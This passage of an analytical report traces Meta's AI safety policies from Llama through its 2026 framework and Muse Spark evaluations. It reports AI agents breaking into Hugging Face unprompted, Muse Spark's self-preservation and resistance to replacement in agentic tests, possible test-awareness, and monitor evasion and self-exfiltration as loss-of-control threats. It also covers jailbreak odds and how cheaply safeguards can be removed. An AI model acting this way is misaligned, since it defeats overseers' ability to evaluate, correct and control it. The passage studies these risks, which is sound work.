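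Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether Meta's safety staff could tell if a release was a good idea. LeCun described the process for Llama 2, which included removing the most toxic training data, thousands of hours of red-teaming, a trial by friendly hackers and rewards for people who reported weaknesses. He also said that Meta had vetted the people who could download the first LLaMA, but he did not mention the leak that followed.

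The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, asked whether the public should trust companies to do all the testing themselves. LeCun answered that this is why regulations exist, and gave driving assistance and medical imaging as examples. Unlike a general-purpose model, both have a defined use, so regulators can decide in advance what safe performance means. Ding suggested letting outside researchers study models at several stages of training, and the third witness, Benjamin Jensen, proposed something like the Food and Drug Administration for AI. Warner thought LeCun was still mostly saying that the decision should stay with the companies.

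### Bletchley Park

At a London event before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, Clegg said that new technologies always lead to excessive zeal among advocates and excessive pessimism among critics. He compared the concern about AI to past moral panics about video games, radio, the bicycle and the internet. The Irish Times' *What happened at the Bletchley Park AI summit?* (2023) quoted these remarks. He also noted that people had once predicted there would be no truck drivers left by 2023, when the United States had a shortage of them (Fortune, 2023).

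The truck driver example is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of dates. The list of moral panics is weaker evidence, because Clegg included only false alarms. Scientists were right to warn about leaded gasoline and the gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

In the same week, Clegg told the BBC that it made more sense to regulate the "use cases" of AI than to micromanage the technology by law. He called the summit worthwhile but did not want distant predictions to push aside "proximate challenges", according to LBC's *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns*. His main example was the coming year's elections, and he wanted governments and companies to cooperate on them "right now".

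Regulating uses works when there is an identifiable user who wants to stay in business. A government can fine a bank whose lending software discriminates, but a fine does little to deter someone who downloads a model to design a pathogen, which is already a crime. Rules on use also don't cover harm that occurs before anyone puts a model to use, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 while OpenAI was testing them.

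Clegg reported in December 2024 that AI content on political and social topics had made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation on Meta's apps during that year's major elections. Preparation may have helped keep the share low. Still, a near-term danger can turn out to be small, so being near-term is not enough reason to prioritize it.

The governments at Bletchley addressed both near and distant harms. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that dealt with bias and privacy and also recognized the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They thought this harm could be deliberate or unintentional and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Meta did not sign because the declaration was for governments.

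On 31 October Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, with LeCun and Andrew Ng among more than 70 initial signatories. The signatories wrote that openness, transparency and broad access needed to be "a global priority", the phrase the Center for AI Safety had used five months earlier about reducing the risk of extinction from AI. They admitted that malicious people could abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent society-wide harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

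The statement was milder than LeCun's posts that week, because the signatories wanted to reduce both current and future harms and did not call any of them imaginary. But they mainly argued against the extreme view that all powerful models must be closed, and someone can reject that view and still think that some should be. The signatories did not say how to recognize a model too dangerous to publish.

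### The promise made in Seoul

Meta made a much more specific promise on 21 May 2024, when it and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments applied to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Each company agreed to assess the risks of such a model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it would stay below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also promised to report publicly on its progress, explain what part outsiders such as governments play in the process, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

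LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that if people realize an AI is not safe, they simply don't build it. Meta committed to this in writing in Seoul, but each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop. That summer, Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have given such promises legal force.

### Kaplan and the EU code of practice

Kaplan took a harder line in 2025, the year Meta also began funding committees to influence state elections. He rejected the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the legal duties that the EU's AI Act places on companies that develop models able to do many kinds of tasks. Independent experts drew up the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

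Eight days later, Kaplan wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that Meta would not sign the code. TipRanks quoted his reasons. He wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. He also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and Siemens, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", and he warned that overreach would hold back AI models in Europe.

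Kaplan did not specify which measures went beyond the Act, so his second reason is hard to assess. His complaint about uncertainty is surprising, because companies that declined the code gave up the legal certainty it offered to signatories, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). However, the code could be an officially recognized way to comply and still contain vague terms. The business letter gives him little support, because it asked for a delay to the Act and came out a week before the final code. The French developer Mistral signed both the letter and the code.

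The safety chapter applies only to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk, and Meta had used almost four times that number for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A company that signs must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. For each model, it must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, report its reasoning, and usually let independent experts test the model. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

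| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU safety chapter, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mostly those stronger than any then released | Those that match the most advanced | Those with systemic risk under the AI Act |
| Who sets the limit on risk | No limit required | The company | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| Duty to hold back a model | None | If risk stays above the company's threshold | If the remaining risk is unacceptable |
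| Who checks | No outside authority | No outside authority | The AI Office |
| Meta's answer | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |

Much of the chapter resembles what Meta had promised in Seoul, so the refusal is harder to explain as an objection to the idea of catastrophic risk. The chapter requires safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them, including by further training, and requires the company to take its release method into account. This would have been especially difficult for an open-weights developer. As Tristan Harris told senators, Llama 2's safeguards could be removed for little money. Kaplan did not cite this requirement, but it would have been a practical reason to refuse.

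Most of Meta's rivals signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Euronews (2025) reported that the first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic also signed. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so publishing weights did not rule out signing. xAI objected to the copyright provisions and signed only the safety chapter. Meta could have done the same if copyright had been its main concern. The European Commission's list of signatories still did not include Meta in September 2026.

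### Enforcement since August 2026

Meta refused the code but must still comply with the law and show by other means that it does. Companies outside the code will face stricter checks, the Commission has said, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. An open license does not exempt Meta from the law either. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that some open models are exempt from certain paperwork, but models with systemic risk are not.

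The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers, Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, and 3% of Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion would be almost $5 billion. Developers of the most advanced models must address loss of control along with weapons and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Meta therefore has a legal duty in Europe to manage a danger that LeCun had publicly called preposterous.

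Companies have until August 2027 to meet this duty for models, such as Llama 4, that were already on the European market when the rules began in August 2025. Meta has to meet it from the start for any newer model it offers in Europe.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set asked some of the world's most advanced developers about safety, security and outside testing. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported that the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is not publicly known whether Meta received a request, and a request is not a finding of wrongdoing. Meta could still face fines years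 from now. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that, under draft rules from October 2026, several kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on imposing fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

### Did Meta speak with one voice?

On open models, Clegg, LeCun and Zuckerberg all told officials largely what they told the public, including that Meta would not release everything openly.

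Meta's message on catastrophic risk varied with the audience. LeCun ridiculed the danger in interviews and left it out of his Senate statement, while Meta promised governments that it would test for biological weapons and hold back a model whose risks it could not control. A defender could argue that a company can prepare for a danger without expecting it. That defense fits Clegg, who had dismissed the danger only for existing models, better than LeCun, since nobody needs a threshold for intolerable risk if the fear itself is absurd. LeCun told senators that his job did not involve making policy, so part of the difference is between a scientist's opinion and his employer's. But he also spoke for Meta's policy at that hearing, and officials could reasonably wonder which view the company would follow if a promise became expensive to keep.

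Kaplan's objections in 2025 concerned legal clarity, the scope of the Act and European growth. He could have raised them however likely he thought a catastrophe was. They also fitted the politics of the time. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it anyway.

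## How the skepticism shaped Meta's releases and safety rules

Meta's decisions from early 2023 to late 2025 suggest that its leaders' doubt about catastrophic risk affected its written safety rules, which left out loss of control, more than it affected its releases. Such doubt might have led them to defend a model in public as harmless, publish weights by default, test for fewer dangers, or decline to make promises that rivals made. It could also have changed very little, because a company can have reasons unrelated to extinction for giving a model away.

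### The first LLaMA and the senators' letter

Meta offered its first LLaMA only to researchers after a backlash against an earlier model, and not because its leaders feared LLaMA. In November 2022, the company had put online Galactica, an LLM trained on scientific texts, which cited papers that did not exist and described the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta withdrew it after three days of criticism. Asked why LLaMA would be harder to get, LeCun replied that people had thrown "vitriol at our face" the last time, according to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024).

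LeCun's researchers in Paris wanted to release the model openly. Meta's legal and policy teams objected, according to The New York Times (2023), which relied on people familiar with the discussions. The teams feared that people would misuse the model and that Meta would take the blame, as it had for hate speech and misinformation on Facebook. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Zuckerberg that openness could attract regulators.

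In February 2023 Meta released the model to about 4,000 outside researchers. Within days, someone posted it on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies, but the model kept spreading, and Clegg later told Goldman that the attempt to contain it "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". With so many recipients, a leak was nearly certain. If each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the model on, the chance that at least one would was about 98% (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰).

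In a letter of 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread, and that it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They accepted that open models let outsiders find flaws and help small companies compete. But they also reported that LLaMA, when asked, wrote a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, while ChatGPT refused.

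The senators asked how Meta had vetted the researchers, whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers, and whether it had rules for when a model should not be public. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach". Meta did not publish detailed rules for when a model should not be public until twenty months later.

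Most of the harms in the letter were ordinary ones, such as spam, fraud, malware and harassment. LeCun's arguments about machines that want power did not address these harms, nor did his forecast that human-level AI was far off.

### The decision to open Llama 2

Demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders, who began holding weekly calls about whether to publish the next one. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who headed FAIR, argued that an open Llama 2 would improve faster and at lower cost, and would help Meta catch up with its rivals. Other executives asked how Meta would make money from a free product, and what the legal consequences would be if someone used it for a hacking spree. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg ended the discussion by saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Goldman reports no arguments from either side about loss of control.

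When Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, Zuckerberg wrote that a more open ecosystem would "unlock more progress" (Fortune, 2023). According to The Decoder, he answered safety objections that year by saying that the models were still limited. That defense does not require doubting catastrophic risk, since someone who expected superintelligence to be extremely dangerous could still agree that Llama 2 was too weak to pose that danger.

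### The uplift tests for Llama 3.1

By July 2024, when Meta released the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, it had evidence for this argument. Its researchers had run uplift tests, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than with the tools they already have.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta tested whether Llama 3 would help people plan chemical or biological attacks. Teams of two, with either no formal scientific training or a moderate amount, had six hours to plan a fictitious attack, including how they would acquire, produce, weaponize and deliver an agent. Control teams could use only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. The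 teams with Llama 3 did not do significantly better, and Meta concluded that releasing the model carried a low risk of helping such attacks.

This was a much more serious test than asking a chatbot for a recipe and judging whether the answer looked dangerous. But Meta did not publish the number of teams or their scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large an improvement the study could have missed. The study tested planning, not laboratory work, and no team was made up of highly skilled people. Meta also did not say whether the teams used a version of the model that still refused dangerous requests. This matters because users can remove the model's refusals.

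*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the hacking test in more detail. The researchers recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. Each person spent an hour on a simulated break-in using only the internet, then an hour on a different one of similar difficulty with Llama's help.

| Group | Phases completed with Llama, compared with the first hour | Statistically significant? |
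|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% more | No |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | No |

No novice finished either challenge. Everyone used Llama second, so practice could have made the model look more useful than it was. Some participants were also running late for meetings, which could have made it look less useful. Wan and colleagues acknowledged these problems and warned that the study could detect only large effects.

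Suppose novices complete two phases on average, and the change in a person's score between the two challenges has a standard deviation of 1.5 phases. With 31 novices, the study would detect a real improvement of 22% as statistically significant only about a third of the time. To be detected four times out of five, the improvement would have to be nearly 40%. The result therefore rules out a dramatic benefit to novices, but the study could have missed a smaller one that was still useful.

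In a separate test, the researchers let Llama run a simulated ransomware attack by itself. It found open ports and some weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit them failed. The researchers had not tried more elaborate prompting or additional tools, which they said might have helped a skilled attacker.

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Meta's researchers also judged Llama's risks to be comparable to those of other leading models. This comparison is a sensible way to decide whether one release makes things worse, but a poor way to limit the total danger, because several companies can each publish a slightly stronger model and truthfully call its risks comparable to the rest.

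### The Frontier AI Framework

Meta had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025, and it did so on February 3. Its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) applies to models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. It begins with six catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. Three are cyberattacks: an automated end-to-end break-in at a well-defended company, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, and fraud that causes widespread economic damage. In the other three, AI helps amateurs obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact, helps skilled groups make high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones, or helps such groups develop new ones.

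For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are essential steps toward that outcome. It then assigns a model to one of three levels based on how much the model helps someone complete such a step.

| Level | Condition | What Meta promises |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough | Stop development and limit access to a few experts |
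| High | The model gives significant help but does not enable a scenario | Do not release it, and limit access to a core research team |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help | Release is possible |

The pledge to stop development goes further than LeCun's assurance that companies would not deploy an unsafe machine, but it has an exception. If a model appears to enable a scenario, Meta pauses and looks for other barriers to the catastrophe, such as a material the attackers still could not obtain. If it finds one, it adds a scenario for that barrier and tests the model again, and the model may drop to the high risk level. This is reasonable in principle, since an attacker who can complete one step toward an epidemic may not be able to cause one. But it also allows Meta to change the threshold after learning whether a model exceeds it.

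The more important word is "uniquely", which Meta defines to mean that the scenario would not happen without this particular model. If a rival has already published a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model may not meet that definition. The high risk level has a related weakness, because Meta measures how much a model helps compared with existing resources, including existing AI models.

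Suppose a small group has a 2% chance of completing a scenario today, each generation of models adds five percentage points, and reviewers count only an increase of ten points or more as significant. After six generations the chance is 32%, yet no model has reached the high risk level because reviewers compared each one only with the one before. Open releases make this worse because people can keep using the released models, which become the new baseline. In its 2026 framework, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute".

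Meta's leadership makes the final decision. The company set no numerical limits, saying that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough. METR (2025) compared such policies and noted that developers had no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Vague limits were therefore common in the industry. Meta's practice of publishing weights posed a more unusual problem, because the safeguards it listed, such as further training, filters against misuse, blocking by location and staged release, do little once the weights are public. If a model needs these safeguards to stay below the high risk level, Meta cannot safely publish its weights under its own rules.

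In the announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta argued that openness also helps it anticipate risk, because outsiders test its models and report what they find. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release. It called this "a refreshing concession" but pointed out that Meta had already committed itself to that position in Seoul.

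### Why loss of control was missing

The Center for AI Policy's main criticism was that the framework dealt only with misuse. Meta included an outcome only if it was catastrophic, had a plausible causal path that staff could simulate, could not be brought about with existing tools, and would have immediate or irreparable effects. Meta wrote that these conditions let it concentrate on urgent dangers rather than "theoretical risks" that its technology might never present.

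LeCun had argued much the same on Facebook in 2019, when he said that people could not usefully discuss a machine's safety before somebody had the beginnings of a design. This part of Meta's rules matches its leaders' public skepticism more closely than any other. But the first condition could also come from an engineer's wish for rules that staff can test. An engineer might think loss of control is possible but too vague to simulate.

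Meta's staff warned in the framework that deception by a model could spoil test results, and that automated AI research could make a model more capable than it first appeared. They treated both as complications in measuring misuse, not as dangers in themselves. Their scenarios begin with a human attacker, whereas nobody directed OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in 2026. Meta's tests might have shown that a model could carry out such a break-in, but they were not designed to find out whether it would do so without being told.

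The three rivals whose leaders had signed the extinction statement had all addressed this subject in their own policies by then. Google DeepMind published its version the day after Meta did.

| Company and date of policy | Misuse | Systems acting without adequate human control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cyberattacks, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Autonomy, including self-copying and self-improvement |
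| Anthropic, October 2024 | The same four kinds of weapon, with cyberattacks under study | Automated AI research |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | No separate category |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Cyberattacks and the same four kinds of weapon | Automated AI research, and systems that deceive their overseers |

One would expect this pattern if leaders' beliefs affect which dangers a company covers, but four companies are a small sample, and a heading in a policy does not show that the company has a good plan. Anthropic's threshold, for example, concerned the ability to automate research, which could lead to a loss of control but is not the same thing.

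### Outside gradings

The Future of Life Institute is one of two non-profits that have tried to grade this work. Its president is Max Tegmark, who debated against LeCun in Toronto. For its AI Safety Index, independent experts grade companies based on their published policies, safety practices and answers to questions. In December 2024, seven reviewers, including Bengio and Russell, gave Meta an F, the lowest grade among the six companies. In July 2025, after publishing its framework, Meta got a D in a revised index, while Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

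SaferAI, a French organization, mainly assesses companies' written risk management policies. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, although Google DeepMind's policy covered deception and automated research.

Both gradings give credit for disclosure, so a careful company that publishes little can do badly. Neither measures how dangerous a company's models are. The institute's choice of reviewers may also have affected the grades, since Bengio and Russell had argued with LeCun in public for years. The same index gave no company better than a D for its plans to keep future AI from causing an existential catastrophe. That included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Skepticism alone therefore cannot explain Meta's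 low grade in that area.

### How much influence did LeCun have?

LeCun did not run the teams that built most of the Llama models; Meta's generative AI group developed Llama 2, 3 and 4. He wrote on X in 2025 that he had played a "very indirect" role in the first Llama and had pushed for the open release of Llama 2, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role*. Llama 4 had disappointed people by then, which gave him a reason to distance himself, but earlier reporting supports his account. The newsletter ARPU, citing the Wall Street Journal, noted that he had also given up managing FAIR years earlier to work as an individual researcher.

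LeCun influenced Meta by persuading Zuckerberg, and his reported arguments were about competition. After ChatGPT appeared, he told Zuckerberg in a lunch line that Meta had to match OpenAI's technology and that websites like Facebook could become extinct. At dinner, Zuckerberg told LeCun he was probably right, according to The New York Times. LeCun had long argued that open code would attract outside researchers and speed up Meta's work.

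That belief predated the dispute over Llama. When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun first asked whether Facebook would publish its research. Zuckerberg told him not to worry because the company already published its software. The product side came to share the view. Fortune (2024) reported that Manohar Paluri, a vice president in the generative AI group, called it "ridiculous" to imagine a world that closed off AI. Given this history, Meta might well have released Llama 2 even if LeCun had never spoken about extinction.

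Meta also had a commercial reason to give Llama away. It earns its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so a free release cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI. Llama 2's license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, a limit aimed mainly at its biggest competitors rather than at dangerous users.

Elon Musk had warned about AI for a decade, but his company xAI still published the weights of a Grok model. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, told Goldman that he did not oppose open LLMs, but did not think it "appropriate to keep releasing ever more powerful versions". People who feared a catastrophe could therefore accept the release of a weak model, and Llama 2 and 3 were weak enough that Meta's decisions to release them are little evidence of what its leaders believed.

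Skepticism probably made Meta's release decisions easier. Executives who expected disaster would have had more reason to demand stronger tests and to ask in advance at what point Meta would stop releasing models. But in the reported discussions about LLaMA and Llama 2, the people urging caution worried about regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity, and Zuckerberg overruled them to catch up with OpenAI.

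A much stronger model would have been a better test of whether Meta's leaders would give up openness for safety, but by the time they faced that choice, their commercial plans had changed too. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported in December 2025 that Meta was working on a model, codenamed Avocado, that it might keep closed and sell access to. Zuckerberg had written in July that superintelligence would require care about what Meta released, so he now had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to keep a model closed.

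## LeCun's departure and Meta's risk policy afterwards

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. On 8 April 2026, the company published its first safety rules to treat loss of control as a catastrophic risk. LeCun's own account of his exit gives little support to the idea that Meta began to take the danger seriously once its best-known skeptic had gone, although the timing suggests it.

### Why LeCun left

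LeCun announced on Facebook on 19 November 2025 that he was starting a company to continue his research program on "Advanced Machine Intelligence", according to The Star's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun leaving for startup* (2025). He wanted to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. He said on LinkedIn that an independent company could take the technology into industries outside Meta's main business, The Decoder reported. He also thanked Zuckerberg and wrote that Meta would be a partner.

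He was blunter in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, which The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarized. He said Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled" and that some people there, perhaps including Wang, wanted him to stop telling the world that LLMs were a dead end on the way to superintelligence. Wang had technically become his boss, and LeCun said he had no research experience. LeCun also said Meta had "fudged a little bit" the published test results for Llama 4, after which Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the generative AI group. He said it had become "politically difficult" for him to stay.

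In March LeCun told WIRED that Meta had needed to catch up with other companies on LLMs, "which is not my interest". He had told Zuckerberg that he could develop world models "faster, cheaper, and better" elsewhere, according to eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026).

Research freedom was another source of friction. The Decoder, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, wrote that LeCun had struggled to get money for basic research while Meta spent billions on new projects and prominent hires. Meta had also tightened control over what researchers could publish. Insiders said he had considered leaving in mid-2025, after a reorganization reduced his team's influence.

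In these accounts, LeCun did not complain that Meta was too careless or too worried about AI risk. His silence is fairly good evidence that he did not leave over safety. He had reason to be tactful in November, but by January he was accusing former colleagues of manipulating results, so tact is unlikely to have kept him from mentioning a dispute over safety. His departure is indirectly connected to safety, because he had long argued that LLMs were hard to control, but when he explained his exit, he objected to them as a route to intelligence.

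LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris. Alexandre LeBrun runs it, and LeCun is executive chairman. Smith (2025) reported in December that the company was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion before launching. It reached that figure in March 2026, when it raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Samsung, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Meta did not invest, although eWeek reported that the two companies were discussing a partnership.

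On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". The company is turning LeCun's objective-driven AI into a commercial product. He told the Financial Times that early versions should be ready within a year and full-scale systems a few years later. He now has a financial interest in persuading people that LLMs are the wrong approach.

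### How Meta defined loss of control

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta kept its four criteria for including a risk almost unchanged: the outcome must be plausible enough to simulate, catastrophic, out of reach without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 Meta had used these criteria to exclude "theoretical risks". It added loss of control to the new framework by describing it in a way that met the criteria, without relaxing them.

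Meta uses the term in the usual sense, a failure of human control that people cannot feasibly reverse, but limits it to AI that could have significant effects in the real world. Its staff looked for controls that would have to fail along many of the paths to disaster, rather than trying to list every disaster that might follow. They chose two such failures as the outcomes to prevent.

One is losing the ability to evaluate a system's safety before deployment. This could happen if AI sped up AI development so much that new abilities appeared faster than staff could test them, or if a model's behavior in tests no longer predicted its behavior in use. The other is losing the ability to monitor a system in operation, either because the AI disables or corrupts its monitors or because it changes its behavior to avoid detection. Meta treats the loss of either ability much like an emergency, whether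 or not the system is actually dangerous.

This makes the danger testable, but it relies on an assumption, which Meta states in a footnote, that catastrophic harm would eventually follow once a system stopped performing as intended. Someone who shares LeCun's views could reply that a system might evade its monitors and still do nothing terrible. Meta's position is more cautious because it does not require proof that evasion can lead to disaster.

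Staff run the tests in two stages. They first check for basic abilities, such as consistently completing software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, or carrying out a side task while doing an assigned one. If a model passes any of these checks, they run harder tests, including whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer or get around a monitor without being noticed. Staff also measure how often a model deceives or misbehaves, since it may seldom do things it is able to do.

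Meta also listed dangers it considered too poorly understood to set thresholds for. In one, people gradually come to depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer review or override its decisions. In another, an AI steals its own weights, copies itself, or acquires money and computing power "as an instrumental means" to its objectives. This is instrumental convergence, which LeCun had told Russell mattered only in a fantasy world. Meta promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave, covering "acquiescence to shutdown" and the absence of "coercive power-seeking behavior".

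### Thresholds, qualifiers and decisions

Meta kept three risk levels but changed both the conditions for reaching them and the consequences.

| Level | Condition in 2026 | Response in 2025 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
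| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |

A model can now reach the critical level by being a material factor in a threat scenario during development, even if attackers could carry out the scenario without it. This partly closes a gap in the 2025 rules, under which a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's from counting as critical.

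The responses are more permissive. In the main text, Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, but its summary table requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", without giving a number. The new wording makes stopping an exception rather than the default, although the old "stop" was never likely to mean stopping forever, since developers need some way to resume work after fixing a problem.

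Meta also qualifies its security commitment for critical models, promising tighter control of the weights to prevent theft or tampering "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The corresponding promise for high-risk models has no such qualifier, so Meta left itself more room to consider cost when protecting its most dangerous models. If protecting a model required locking out most engineers and delaying a product by six months, an executive could argue that it was not commercially practicable.

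The executive making that argument could be the one who decides. Wang, the chief AI officer, and a director of alignment and risk who works under him assign each model its risk level, and Wang must approve deployment. He is also responsible for building models that can compete with those of OpenAI and Google. Meta said it would let employees report violations anonymously and protect them from retaliation, but the reports would go to Wang and the director as well as to an internal governance team. The rules improve on the 2025 framework by naming the decision-makers, where the earlier version left decisions to Meta's leadership in general, but they give nobody outside the company the power to veto a release.

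### What Meta found in the Muse models

Meta first applied the framework to Muse Spark, which it launched the same day. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, gives the results in detail. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers the successor, which Meta released on 9 July. Outside developers' software can send requests to Muse Spark 1.1 on Meta's servers through an application programming interface (API).

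| Assessment or test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | High | High |
| Cybersecurity risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
| Loss-of-control risk | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Hacking challenges solved on one attempt (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Score for harmful behavior (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7% | 1.1% |
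| Score for reasoning about itself and its situation | 29.3% | 55.1% |

For Muse Spark, a "high" rating meant that Meta's staff could not rule out that releasing the model without safeguards might materially help someone carry out one of the threat scenarios. The rating did not mean Meta had shown that either model could produce a weapon. After adding safeguards, including refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse, the staff judged Muse Spark's remaining risk to be moderate or lower.

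The deployed version of Muse Spark scored 98% on a test of refusing dangerous biology requests. Meta's minimum standard was much lower. For example, Meta would accept a model that refused or safely answered 80% of ordinary dangerous requests and 40% of those disguised by known methods of attack. If a model had a 40% chance of resisting each disguised request, independently of the others, someone who tried five times would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of getting through at least once. Monitoring might catch that person, but a model that only just met the standard would depend heavily on monitoring.

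Meta rated Muse Spark's loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower because the model's software and research abilities were too limited to speed up AI development beyond what staff could evaluate. The model also struggled to pursue a hidden objective without doing noticeably worse at its main task. Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that Muse Spark lacked the autonomous capability needed to pose such risks.

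The detailed results were less reassuring, with Meta finding some tendency toward "self-preservation and resistance to discontinuation" in controlled tests. The Agentic Misalignment test gives a model work in a fictional organization and an opportunity to do harm, for example to avoid being replaced. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, compared with 51.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and zero for both OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The framework gave 50% as an example of the highest acceptable score. Because Meta published that limit on the day it launched the model, outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the limit before or after seeing the result.

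The scenarios were artificial, and a high score does not show that Muse Spark would behave this way in ordinary conversation. But Meta's staff had measured, in a Meta model, the kind of behavior that LeCun and Zador did not expect from machines that had never evolved.

Muse Spark 1.1's score of 1.1% suggests that Meta made a large improvement in three months. But the newer model was also much better at reasoning about its situation, so it may have behaved well only because it recognized the test.

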